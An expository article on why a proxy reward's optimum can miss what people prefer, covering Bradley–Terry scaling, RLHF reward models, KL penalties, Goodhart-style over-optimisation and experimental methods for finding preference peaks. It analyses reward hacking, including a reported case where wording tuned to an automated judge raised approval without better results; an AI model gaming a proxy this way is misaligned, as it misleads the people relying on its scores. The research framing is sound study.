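# Proxy reward optima and the peak of human preference

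## What does it mean for a proxy's optimum to miss what people prefer?

Designers of instruments, pictures, machines and software often use a rule that scores every option, but the highest-scoring option may not be the one people like best. For example, according to the two leading theories of why some musical intervals sound pleasant, the best octave has a frequency ratio of exactly 2:1, or 12.00 semitones. But when 196 online listeners rated slightly different tunings of the octave in *Timbral effects on consonance disentangle psychoacoustic mechanisms and suggest perceptual origins* (Marjieh, Harrison and colleagues, 2024), pleasantness was highest at 11.94 and 12.08 semitones.

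The rule in such a case is a proxy reward, a score that someone optimises in place of what people prefer. (The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to raise a numerical score.) Some proxies are theory-derived, meaning that a person bases the score on an idea of what makes an option good, such as exact frequency ratios for a musical interval, colour accuracy for a photograph or least energy use for a walking aid. Others, called learned rewards or reward models, are fitted to human judgements, usually choices between two outputs. Either kind can miss what people prefer. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a self-driving car, whose designer would have to weigh arrival time against comfort, traffic law and much else that is hard to measure. Learned rewards avoid that work, but they often fail on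 behaviour unlike that in their training data.

Whether a score is a proxy depends on its user's goal. In *Influence of Power Delivery Timing on the Energetics and Biomechanics of Humans*, researchers varied when a powered hip exoskeleton assisted its wearer's stride. They had expected wearers to prefer the timings that reduced the metabolic energy used in walking, but found no such link. Because their aim was to save energy, they concluded that preference might be a poor guide for tuning the device. For a designer who wants a device that people like to wear, preference is the aim and energy saving is the proxy.

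### Displacement and preference loss

Let x be the feature that varies, such as the tuning of an interval or the timing of a motor, r(x) the proxy's score, and u(x) how much people like the result. The proxy optimum is the x with the highest r, and the preference peak is the x with the highest u, meaning the option people like best when asked directly. There may be more than one preference peak, as with the octave, and the apparent peak can shift with the set of options offered, which psychologists call a range effect.

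The displacement is the distance between the proxy optimum and the preference peak along the feature x. For the octave, it is 0.06 semitones to the lower peak and 0.08 to the upper, which puts the peaks at frequency ratios of about 1.993 and 2.009, where the theories predict 2. The preference loss is how much less people like the proxy optimum than the preference peak, measured as u at the peak minus u at the proxy optimum. Displacement is in units of the feature (semitones, milliseconds) and preference loss is in units of liking, so measuring one does not give the other.

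For a smooth peak, a simple relation connects them. If the peak lies at m, then at a small distance d from it

u(m + d) ≈ u(m) + u′(m)·d + ½·u″(m)·d².

At the top of a smooth curve the slope u′(m) is zero, so the middle term drops out. The second derivative u″(m) is negative there, because the curve bends downwards. Writing k for its size, the curvature of the peak, gives

preference loss ≈ k·d²/2.

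Halving the displacement therefore cuts the loss to a quarter. On a broad peak, where k is small, a proxy optimum can be visibly away from the preferred point with almost no loss. On a narrow peak, the same displacement can cause a considerable loss. So finding a displacement in an experiment is not enough to show that people would mind it.

The relation holds only near the peak. If liking peaks at a sharp corner, or is still rising when the feature reaches the end of its possible range, the slope does not fall to zero at the peak and the loss grows roughly in proportion to d. A single parabola also cannot describe a curve with two peaks, such as the one around the exact octave, which lies in the dip between them. Some outputs have no obvious feature to measure. Two essays differ in many ways, so the displacement between them is defined only after someone picks a dimension such as length.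 Measuring their preference loss doesn't require that choice, because readers can say which essay they like better.

### From choices to a scale

Such a choice between two options is a paired comparison. It asks little of the rater, who does not have to decide what a 5 out of 7 means, but it yields only a winner and a loser. Turning many of these outcomes into values of u takes a model of how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, starts from the assumption that every option has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge picks A over B with probability p_A/(p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as the exponential of a scale value u turns this into a logistic curve:

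P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B))).

People choose two options equally often when their scale values are equal. If A's value is 0.4 higher than B's, about 60% choose A, and if it is 2 higher, about 88% do. Adding the same constant to every u changes no probability, so the scale has no natural zero and a single value of u means nothing on its own.

On this scale, preference loss has a concrete meaning. It fixes the share of people (or of repeated choices) that would go to the preferred setting in a direct contest with the proxy optimum. Take an invented peak with curvature k = 0.8:

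| Displacement | Preference loss | Share choosing the preferred setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.025 | 50.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 59.9% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 83.2% |

An experimenter would need about 1,500 independent choices for the 95% margin of error around a 52.5% share to exclude an even split, but only about 100 for a 59.9% share.

The model is as much a convenience as a theory of choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends it for its simple training rule but acknowledges that it does not capture every source of variation in preference. The model gives each option one value for all judges, so it cannot distinguish a group that splits 50–50 because half love A and half love B from a group in which nobody cares.

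### How developers train and use a reward model

Reward models matter most today in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adapts a language model to what its users want. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a human rater marks the better one, often under written guidelines. Developers then train the reward model on many of these rated pairs. The reward model is usually another language model with its output layer replaced, so that it takes a request and an answer and returns a single number.

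To train the reward model, the program subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score for each pair. It converts the difference into a probability using the Bradley–Terry formula and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as the error. The error is about 0.51 if the chosen answer scores 0.4 higher and about 0.91 if it scores 0.4 lower. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average error over the whole dataset. This is logistic regression on score differences.

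The resulting scores have no fixed zero, so *From Approximation to Emergence* advises against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. Reward models also usually predict at most 60–75% of new human choices correctly, according to Lambert and Calandra (2023) in *The Alignment Ceiling*, who take the figure from work published in 2022.

The policy is the system whose outputs the reward model scores, and it can be any model or rule that produces outputs. There are two common ways to optimise a policy against a reward model. In best-of-n, the policy produces n outputs and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy unchanged, and a larger n means a more extensive search for a high score. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the policy's outputs, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable.

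Developers usually restrain the second process. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the quantity that the algorithm maximises as

average reward-model score − λ · KL(policy ‖ starting policy),

where λ is a number that the developer sets. KL divergence measures how far the optimised policy's distribution of outputs has moved from the starting policy's. To compute it, take each possible output y, find the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and average these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights:

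KL = Σ new(y) · log( new(y) / old(y) ).

The divergence is zero if the policy hasn't changed. If a policy used to give each of two answers half the time and now gives the first one 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37, using natural logarithms. If the first answer had originally come up only 1% of the time, the divergence would be about 3.8. The penalty is therefore heaviest on outputs that the starting policy hardly ever produced.

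The restraint is meant to prevent over-optimisation, which means optimising a proxy past the point where the true objective starts to fall. Finding that point requires measuring preference again at each stage, either by asking people or, in many experiments, by using a gold reward model, a separate model that substitutes for the human judge.

### Correlation, ranking and the maximum

People who call a proxy "good" may mean that its score rises and falls with preference, that it ranks pairs of options correctly, or that its top-scoring option is the one people like best. These are separate claims, but people often cite evidence for one as if it supported another.

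*Correlated Proxies* makes the claim about correlation precise. A score counts as a proxy for a base policy if, across the situations and actions that arise under that policy, its correlation r with the true reward is above zero. This condition excludes scores that nobody would call proxies, such as the exact opposite of what people want, since it would be no surprise that optimising those made people unhappy. In one of the paper's cases, a traffic simulator has a few automated cars among human drivers. With ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter total commuting time, so speed qualifies as a proxy. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained the automated cars to maximise average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became worse than under the base policy.

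By this definition, reward hacking occurs when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy did. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the same threshold. Falling below it is a worse result than a positive preference loss, which compares the proxy optimum with the best available option rather than with the base policy. A policy can fall well short of the preference peak and still please people more than the base policy did.

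Developers most often test the claim about ranking. Razin and colleagues define a reward model's accuracy as the proportion of output pairs, drawn in some stated way, that it puts in the same order as the true reward. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, and it can change when the pairs come from somewhere else. It only roughly predicts what happens after optimisation. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance, with similar accuracies leading to different policies. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise concludes from later studies that high accuracy on familiar data does not guarantee a policy that behaves as people want.

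A designer who takes the top-scoring option depends on the claim about the maximum, which concerns a single point, while the other two claims concern averages over many points. A proxy that ordered every possible pair correctly would have its maximum in the right place, but one that misorders even a single pair may not. For example, if a proxy ranks 100 options perfectly except that it puts the worst one first, it is wrong on 99 of the 4,950 pairs. It is therefore 98% accurate, yet its optimum is the option that people like least.

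In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) provide a real dataset for checking all three claims. They had ten openly available reward models score more than 7,000 things, people and concepts as answers to the question of what is the greatest ever. They compared the resulting rankings with one from a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million paired comparisons of the same items. The human and model rankings had a mean Kendall's tau of 0.29. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.29 means agreement on roughly 64% of pairs. The correlation was positive for every model, so the rankings were better than chance, but the models disagreed with the visitors about the top of the list. The visitors' first choice, "Universe", had a mean rank of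 320 among the models. Five models put "Unconditional love" first, one put "Sports bra" first, and another put the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first.

The human data in this comparison are weak. The visitors were volunteers and not a representative sample, they saw pictures that the models did not, and their question, "Which do you rank higher?", was not quite the one given to the models. These problems do not affect one result, which does not involve the visitors. The ten models ranked five different items first, so for any group of people with a single favourite, at least four of those five items are not that favourite.

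## Why can an accurate proxy have its maximum in the wrong place?

A proxy can give the wrong number for every option and still have its maximum in the right place. If r(x) = u(x) + 10, every score is 10 points too high, but the options keep their order, so the best one still scores highest. The same holds for any strictly increasing transformation, such as doubling the scores or taking their exponentials. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses the added constant to show that an imperfect proxy need not do harm. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so a larger n cannot systematically lower true reward here. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the scale also matters, because the algorithm weighs the average score against the penalty. A policy trained on doubled scores moves further from its starting point, but towards the same outputs.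 Numerical errors therefore misplace the maximum only if they change the order of the options near the top.

### Perfect ranking, wrong optimum

Suppose people's liking for a setting x is u(x) = −(x − 6)², the proxy is r(x) = −(x − 9)², and raters have compared only settings from 0 to 5.

| Setting x | Liking u | Proxy score r | Inside the rated range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −36 | −81 | yes |
| 3 | −9 | −36 | yes |
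| 5 | −1 | −16 | yes |
| 6 | 0 | −9 | no |
| 9 | −9 | 0 | no |

Both curves keep rising from 0 to 5, so the proxy orders every pair in that range correctly. Its correlation with liking across the six whole-number settings is 0.996. A designer who checked accuracy and correlation there would find nothing wrong. But liking peaks at 6, while the proxy peaks at 9, which people like no better than 3. The displacement is 3 and the preference loss is 9. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a loss that large means people would choose 6 over 9 more than 99.9% of the time.

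As the designer raises x, the score keeps climbing, while liking peaks at 6 and then drops. Choosing 5, the best setting anyone had rated, would have left liking only 1 below its peak. Whether the proxy leaves people worse off depends on where the designer began. A setting of 9 is much better than 1, where u is −25, but worse than 4, where u is −4.

### Selection on error

A proxy's maximum can also be in the wrong place because choosing the highest score favors items whose scores are too high. Suppose each item's score is r = u + e, where u is its true value, measured from the average, and e is an error independent of u. The top-scoring item probably has both a high u and a positive e. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated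 the item's value.

If u and e are Gaussian, with means of zero and variances a and b, then

expected u, given r = r · a/(a + b).

The fraction is the share of the score's variance that comes from true value. With a = b = 1, half of any high score is error, and the best of n items comes out as follows:

| Items to choose from | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Average true value of the best item |
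|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The item with the highest proxy score is often not the best one, and its average shortfall grows from 0.45 to 0.95 as the search gets bigger. Even so, a bigger search always yields something that people like more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) concludes that if independent Gaussian error were a reward model's only problem, true reward would rise whenever the proxy score did, so the decline measured in its experiments must have some other cause.

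*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* uses the same Gaussian assumption to relate a reward model's accuracy to how much its user loses. Under that assumption, a proxy that orders 75% of pairs correctly has a true-value share of one half, while at 60% the share is only about a tenth. Reward models are usually 60–75% accurate, but these accuracies don't translate directly into shares because some of the misses come from disagreement among raters.

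Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the assumption of independence. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) If u and e are jointly Gaussian with covariance c, the multiplier for very high scores becomes (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). The numerator is the covariance between the proxy and true value, so the expected true value keeps rising with the score for any positively correlated proxy. But the correlation between score and true value among items above a cut-off shrinks towards zero as the cut-off rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination benign. Someone who looked only at the top-scoring items would see almost no relation between score and value, even though stricter selection would still raise the expected true value.

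### Errors with heavy tails

That steady rise depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Let u be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and keep only the items that score above a high cut-off t:

| Type of error | Chance of an error above t | Average true value of the items kept |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1 | shrinks roughly like exp(−t²/2) | about t/2, so it keeps rising |
| Exponential, mean 1 | exp(−t) | levels off at 1 |
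| Power law | 1/t³ | about 3/t, so it falls back towards 0 |

The power-law error is heavy-tailed, meaning its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The most likely way for an item to score 30 is then an ordinary true value plus one enormous error, so we learn almost nothing about u from a score of 30. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more generally, in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, that if the error is independent and heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense), and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value of items above the cut-off returns to the overall average as the cut-off rises. It can't drop below the average, because an item with more true value always has at least as good a chance of passing the cut-off. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation remains useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error.

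A KL penalty offers little protection here. With the power law above, an error exceeds 1,000 about once in a billion outputs. A policy that produced such outputs once in a thousand would raise its average score by about 1.5, at a KL divergence of only about 0.013. The other 999 outputs would be as good or bad as before. If the policy instead produced errors above a million, just often enough to raise the average score by the same amount, the divergence would be about 0.00003.

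Kwa and colleagues looked for signs of such errors in two openly available reward models. One of them gave roughly Gaussian scores to 16,000 texts written by a chat model. A search for token strings with very high scores found little to exploit. Using the best string for 1% of outputs would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. These tests measured scores rather than errors, and no search could cover every possible string. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) plotted gold-model scores for 8,192 responses to each of four prompts and found departures from a Gaussian, particularly in the tails. The Gaussian formula is therefore least reliable for the extreme items that a hard search selects.

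Even light-tailed error can cause over-optimisation if it depends on true value. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the error is Gaussian and averages zero at every level of true value, but it affects only mediocre items, those within one standard deviation of the average. Nearly all very high scores then belong to mediocre items, and the average true value of items above a score cut-off never exceeds 1, however high the cut-off. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some such dependence explains why reward models with apparently light tails still show over-optimisation.

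Dependence between error and true value can also push the result below the average. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, true value u is never negative and averages 1, and the least valuable items receive the largest errors. In one version, the chance that an item's error exceeds x is exp(−u(x² − 1)) for x above 1. The expected true value of the items kept rises to nearly 2 at a cut-off of about 4, then falls to about 0.0025 at a cut-off of 20, close to the minimum of 0.

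### Features that the score leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies with no random error. Its model describes the world by several attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Every attribute has a lowest possible value. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes.

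If optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy score, and using those resources on an attribute in the proxy would raise the score. So the state could not have been the proxy optimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. People value the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four may add up to at most 100. Designers optimise only the first two because they are easier to measure. Suppose each attribute has a minimum of 0, and the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement,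 the total rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 and diversity and well-being at 0. If the system had started with all four at 5, every step would have lowered the total. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, the total rose, levelled off and fell, and it ended below its starting level for every pair of attributes they tried as the proxy.

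The score in this example measures revenue and engagement exactly, so measuring them better would not help. The damage occurs when omitted features compete with the scored ones for resources. If an omitted feature doesn't compete with them, it keeps its value while the score rises, and people gain throughout.

### Scores beyond the rated range

The error in the proxy with its optimum at 9 comes entirely from extending a curve past the settings that anyone rated, since the proxy has no random error and omits no feature. Any proxy of the form −(x − p)², with p at 5 or above, ranks the settings from 0 to 5 perfectly. If p is 5.5, the optimum falls just short of the peak and the loss is 0.25, but if p is 20, people would like the proxy optimum far less than the worst setting in the rated range.

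How often people choose each option gives more information than the order alone. Liking differs by 3 between settings 4 and 5, so about 95% of choices should go to 5. The proxy with p = 9 has a difference of 9 and predicts 99.99%. About a hundred choices would usually be enough to detect the discrepancy, and a developer who fitted p to the frequencies would get 6. This depends on liking being a parabola. If liking followed the same curve up to 5 and then stayed level, raters would make the same choices among settings from 0 to 5, but they would like 5 and 9 equally.

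In RLHF, the KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the outputs developers used to train the reward model. But distance is only a rough guide to error. Wahi points out that a proxy may stay accurate far from the starting policy, but may also have a large error close by, which optimisation can exploit just by making a few outputs more common.

In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues showed how a small faulty region of the proxy can come to determine most selections. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy agree with true reward except among the proxy's top-scoring answers, where a higher score meant lower true reward. True reward under best-of-n eventually fell as n grew. When the faulty region was the top 5%, a softer selection rule, tuned with access to true reward, achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onwards. The chance that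 best-of-n picks an answer from the top 5% is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for one answer, 51% for 14 and 92% for 50.

### When true value rises, levels off or falls

To classify such outcomes, Khalaf and colleagues line up all outputs by proxy score, from the lowest percentile to the highest, and follow true reward along the line. As n grows, best-of-n picks its winner from ever closer to the top end. They distinguish four regimes:

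- true reward improves throughout;
- it rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking;
- it falls and then rises, which they call reward grokking;
- it declines from the start.

Their definition of "reward hacking" requires only that true reward fall from the highest point it reached, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues reserve the term for a result worse than the base policy. A plateau, where true reward is flat at the top end, is the borderline case.

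| Mechanism | Condition | True value as optimisation gets harder |
|---|---|---|
| Selection on error | independent Gaussian error | rises throughout |
| Selection on error | independent exponential error | rises to a plateau |
| Selection on error | independent heavy-tailed error | rises, then returns to the average |
| Selection on error | largest errors on the worst items | can rise, then fall below the average |
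| Omitted feature | competes with the scored features | rises and then falls, or falls at once from a balanced start |
| Omitted feature | does not compete | rises throughout |
| Extrapolation | preference peak lies before the proxy optimum | rises, then falls |
| Extrapolation | liking levels off outside the rated range | rises to a plateau |
| Extrapolation | proxy optimum lies before the preference peak | rises throughout |

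Wahi reports a case that resembles a plateau. After a system's prompt was revised to use vocabulary that an automated judge favoured, the judge's approval rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. We can't tell whether further optimisation would have done harm, because this is a before-and-after comparison from one deployment.

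Khalaf and colleagues derive the regimes from the slope of true reward at the two ends of the line. The slope at the top does determine what happens at very large n. Their theorem that average true reward changes direction at most once as n grows holds if true reward has only one peak along the line, but not in general. For example, if outputs between the 37th and 90th percentiles and those above the 99.9th are worth 1, and all others are worth 0, the average true reward under best-of-n is 0.53 at n = 1, 0.68 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 50 and 0.63 at n = 1,000. Without the single-peak assumption, a tester who sees true reward fall can't conclude that it will keep falling. An early rise also isn't enough to locate the best n.

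### Must an incomplete proxy fail?

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* sets out and tries to repair a sweeping argument suggested by the result about omitted attributes. The argument is that maximising an incomplete proxy drives every omitted attribute to its minimum, and that this outcome is bad, so maximising an incomplete proxy is bad.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved the first premise but noted that the resulting state "may not even be suboptimal". Neth gives a case in which it is optimal. Suppose people value x + 2y, resources limit x + y to 5, and the proxy is y alone. Spending everything on y then maximises both the proxy and what people value.

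To exclude such cases, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. For any level of true utility, the set of states that reach it within the resource limit, ignoring the attributes' lower bounds, must be closed and bounded. Loosely, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the resource limit or is undesirable. They prove that under this condition, and only under it, optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough.

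Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong. His example has two features, such as happiness x and beauty y. People value x + y, resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither feature can go below 0, and the proxy is x alone. The total people value is highest, at about 6.64, when both features are about 3.32. The proxy is highest when x is about 4.25 and y is 0. If people start with 3 of each feature, optimizing the proxy lowers their total from 6 to about 4.25. If they start with 2 of each, it raises their total from 4 to about 4.25, even though compactness holds. Compactness therefore doesn't guarantee a loss when the actual lower bounds are this high, because the minimum of 0 limits how much beauty people can lose.

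The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. Passing x + y through a logistic curve creates such a limit, so compactness fails. But the curve is strictly increasing, so people still prefer the same states in the same order and the proxy optimum is still in the wrong place.

Neth proposes two conditions that defenders of the general argument can rely on instead. Minimal Balance requires that in every best feasible state, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. The proxy optimum then cannot be a best state, so there is some preference loss, which is 2.40 in the example. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current state. Optimisation then leads to a worse state than the present one. This condition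 holds for the start at 3 and 3, where the loss is 1.75, but not for the start at 2 and 2.

In support of these conditions, Neth argues that people use proxies because some of what they value is hard to measure, and that these things probably matter. A university department that maximises its number of publications may gain at first by accepting slightly less significant papers. But if significance falls to its minimum, no number of papers is likely to make up for it.

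This reply saves the argument but makes it less general. Actual Balance nearly assumes the conclusion, since it states that fully depleting an omitted feature would leave people worse off than they are now. The theorem adds only that full optimisation will deplete it. Whether a given proxy must fail therefore depends on facts about that proxy and its starting point. The results also describe only the end of optimisation, not how quickly it gets there, so a designer cannot use them to judge whether choosing the best of 50 candidates is already too much. Neth accepts that optimising a proxy can improve matters in the short run.

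The model also assumes that more of every feature is better, which is false for many of the features that designers adjust. An octave, for example, can be too wide or too narrow, and no assumption about resources or lower bounds will locate the tuning that listeners like best.

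## How is the point people prefer found from their choices?

*DT-PBO* (2025), a paper on searching by comparison, distinguishes between modelling someone's preferences completely and finding only their favourite option. Finding only the favourite takes fewer questions, but it may reveal little about a proxy optimum far from the peak.

### Comparing a fixed series in pairs

The simplest procedure is to prepare a few settings, show them two at a time and ask which one the person prefers. Spehar, Wong and colleagues (2015), in *Beauty and the beholder*, did this with random grey textures that varied in spectral slope, a number that sets how much coarse structure an image has relative to fine detail. Each of 22 students judged six textures with slopes 0.3 apart. Every texture appeared with each of the other five, once on the left and once on the right, and the students repeated these 30 trials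 at least six times. Half of the students saw slopes from 0.1 to 1.6 and the other half saw slopes from 0.2 to 1.7, so together the two series covered the range more finely.

Counting each option's wins usually puts the options in the right order. But Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, warn that win counts misrepresent the distances between options, and that they are hard to interpret if some options faced different opponents. A scaling model avoids both problems. In Thurstone's model, which dates from 1927, an option's perceived quality varies from one viewing to the next, following a normal distribution around its true value q. People pick whichever option seems better at that moment. The usual version, Case V, gives every option the same spread, so that

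P(A over B) = Φ((q_A − q_B)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two perceived qualities. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk set σ to 1.4826, so that a difference of one unit means 75% of people choose the better option.

The Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one, which makes little difference. If a one-unit gap between two options means a 75% chance of choosing the higher one in both models, a two-unit gap means 91% in Thurstone's model and 90% in Bradley–Terry. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) recommends Bradley–Terry because its estimates are nearly identical to Thurstone's, it is easier to compute and researchers have extended it in many ways.

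Software usually fits either model by maximum likelihood, which finds the scale values that make the observed choices most probable. But if all 30 people choose C over A, the data put no upper limit on the distance between them. In simulations by Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, keeping such unanimous pairs made the estimated distances too large on average, and dropping them made the distances too small. Their software reduces the bias by assuming that extreme distances are unlikely. An experimenter can also avoid most unanimous answers by choosing settings close enough together that people sometimes disagree.

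The number of pairs grows from 15 for six settings to 190 for twenty. Experimenters can leave out pairs with an obvious winner, which add little information. They also have to choose the range of settings in advance. In the series that ended at 1.6, students did not like the last texture significantly less than those at 1.0 and 1.3, and Spehar and colleagues suspect that 1.6 was not extreme enough. Experimenters cannot locate a peak if the series stops before liking falls, and range effects can shift the apparent peak of any series.

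### Locating a peak between the settings

The winner of a series is only the best of the settings shown. To estimate a peak that lies between them, the experimenter fits a curve to the scale values. Suppose that settings 4, 6 and 8 have Bradley–Terry values of 0, 0.5 and 0.4. This means that 62% of people choose 6 over 4, 60% choose 8 over 4 and 52.5% choose 6 over 8. For three settings spaced h apart, with values a, b and c, the parabola through the points has its vertex at

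middle setting + h(c − a) / (2(2b − a − c)).

Here the vertex is at 6 + (2 × 0.4)/(2 × 0.6), or about 6.67. The curvature k is 0.15, and liking at the vertex is only 0.03 higher than at setting 6, so about 50.8% of people should choose 6.67 over 6. A parabola can pass exactly through any three such points, so the experimenter needs more settings to test whether liking follows one.

A bootstrap estimates how uncertain the peak's location is. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk describe the procedure for scale values. A program draws people at random from the original sample, with replacement, until it has a new sample of the same size, so some people's answers count more than once and others drop out. It recalculates the scale from the new sample, repeats the process at least 500 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. To get an interval for the peak, the program must also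 refit the parabola each time and record the vertex.

The interval is wide when the curve is flat because the peak is where the slope is zero. If the estimated slope is wrong by s, the vertex moves by about s/k, where k is the curvature, so halving the curvature doubles the error in location. Suppose 1,200 people make one choice each, 400 for each pair of settings. For the curve above, the 95% interval runs from about 6.35 to 7.36. If the scale values are only 0, 0.25 and 0.2, the vertex is still at 6.67, but the interval runs from about 6.1 to 9.9, beyond the highest setting tested. About one resample in 60 produces a parabola that bends upwards and has no peak. The experimenter would need roughly four times as many choices to regain the original precision. A designer may not need that precision, though, because on this flatter curve no setting between 6 and 8 is more than 0.07 below the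 peak.

In simulations by Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, bootstrap intervals had about the right width on average, but in a single experiment with few people they could easily be too narrow or too wide. A bootstrap also measures only the uncertainty from sampling people, so it cannot show that the parabola was the wrong curve or that the experimenter asked the wrong question.

### Rating many random settings

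Dense rating does not require a fixed series. Marjieh and colleagues used it for the octave, playing each listener randomly tuned intervals and asking for a pleasantness rating from 1 to 7. Almost every interval received a single rating, so no individual data point meant much. They found the peaks as follows:

1. They converted each listener's ratings to z-scores, which show how far a rating is from that listener's average, in standard deviations. This removes the difference between generous and harsh raters.
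2. At 1,000 evenly spaced points, they took a weighted average of the ratings. This is called kernel smoothing. A rating at distance d from the point had a weight of exp(−d²/(2h²)), where h is the bandwidth, so nearby ratings counted most.
3. A program marked the places where the smoothed curve turned from rising to falling. It merged peaks separated by only a shallow dip and discarded any that did not drop by at least 1% of the curve's total range within half a semitone on each side.
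4. They resampled the listeners 1,000 times and repeated the search. A peak counted as reliable if more than 95% of the resamples had one within half a semitone of it.

A large bandwidth gives a steadier curve but blurs its detail. When Marjieh and colleagues covered 15 semitones with a bandwidth of 0.2, they found a single peak near the octave, at 12.04 semitones. They found the two peaks on either side of the exact octave, 0.14 semitones apart, in a separate experiment that covered half a semitone with a bandwidth of 0.035. A bandwidth of 0.2 would have hidden them, because it merges two equal, narrow peaks unless they are more than 0.4 semitones apart.

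Ratings have drawbacks too. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk note that people use a rating scale differently from one another, and that even the same person can use it differently from day to day. One well-known set of image ratings came from seven sessions, and putting them on a common scale required eight more experiments.

Dense rating also becomes impractical when several features vary. A range of 15 semitones contains 75 stretches of 0.2 semitones, so a three-note chord, which has two intervals to vary, has 5,625 combinations to cover. For such chords, Marjieh and colleagues had listeners search for the combinations they preferred.

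### Letting people adjust the setting

In the method of adjustment, a person moves a control until they like the result best. Setting a slider with 100 distinguishable positions can provide up to 6.6 bits of information, while a choice between two options provides at most one. But a single setting shows only the peak, not the preference loss, which is how much less the person would like the other positions.

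The slider can also influence people's answers. If people stop at the first position that sounds good, their settings will cluster near the starting point. Marjieh and colleagues made listeners try at least three positions before answering. The researchers also reversed the slider's direction in about half of the trials.

An experimenter can give one person several sliders at once, but Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Gibbs Sampling with People*, think it plausible that people find differences easier to judge when only one dimension changes. Their method divides the work among many people. It takes its name from Gibbs sampling, a statistical technique that explores a space of many dimensions by changing one coordinate at a time. For three-note chords it works like this:

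1. A program picks a random chord, described by two intervals.
2. A participant gets a slider that controls one of the intervals and makes the chord as pleasant as possible.
3. The next participant starts from the resulting chord and adjusts the other interval.
4. The chain continues in this way, typically for 40 turns, while other chains start from other random chords.
5. The experimenter pools the chords from all the chains and estimates how densely they fill each region. The densest points are the estimated peaks.

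Harrison and colleagues justify the last step with a choice model similar to Bradley–Terry. They assume a person leaves the slider at position z with a probability proportional to exp(γ·u(z)), where γ is larger when people choose more consistently. The chords in a long chain then follow the same formula across all dimensions, so people most often leave the slider where liking is highest.

If liking follows a parabola with curvature k, the settings form a normal distribution with variance 1/(γk). With k = 0.15, as in the worked example, and γ = 1, their standard deviation is about 2.6. A hundred independent settings would then locate the peak to within about 0.5, roughly as precisely as the 1,200 paired choices. This comparison favors the slider, because the pairs covered only the settings from 4 to 8. It also assumes a long enough slider and errors that follow the formula. Successive turns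 in a chain are not independent, so a real experiment needs more than a hundred turns. Marjieh and colleagues used 200 chains of 40 turns for each type of tone.

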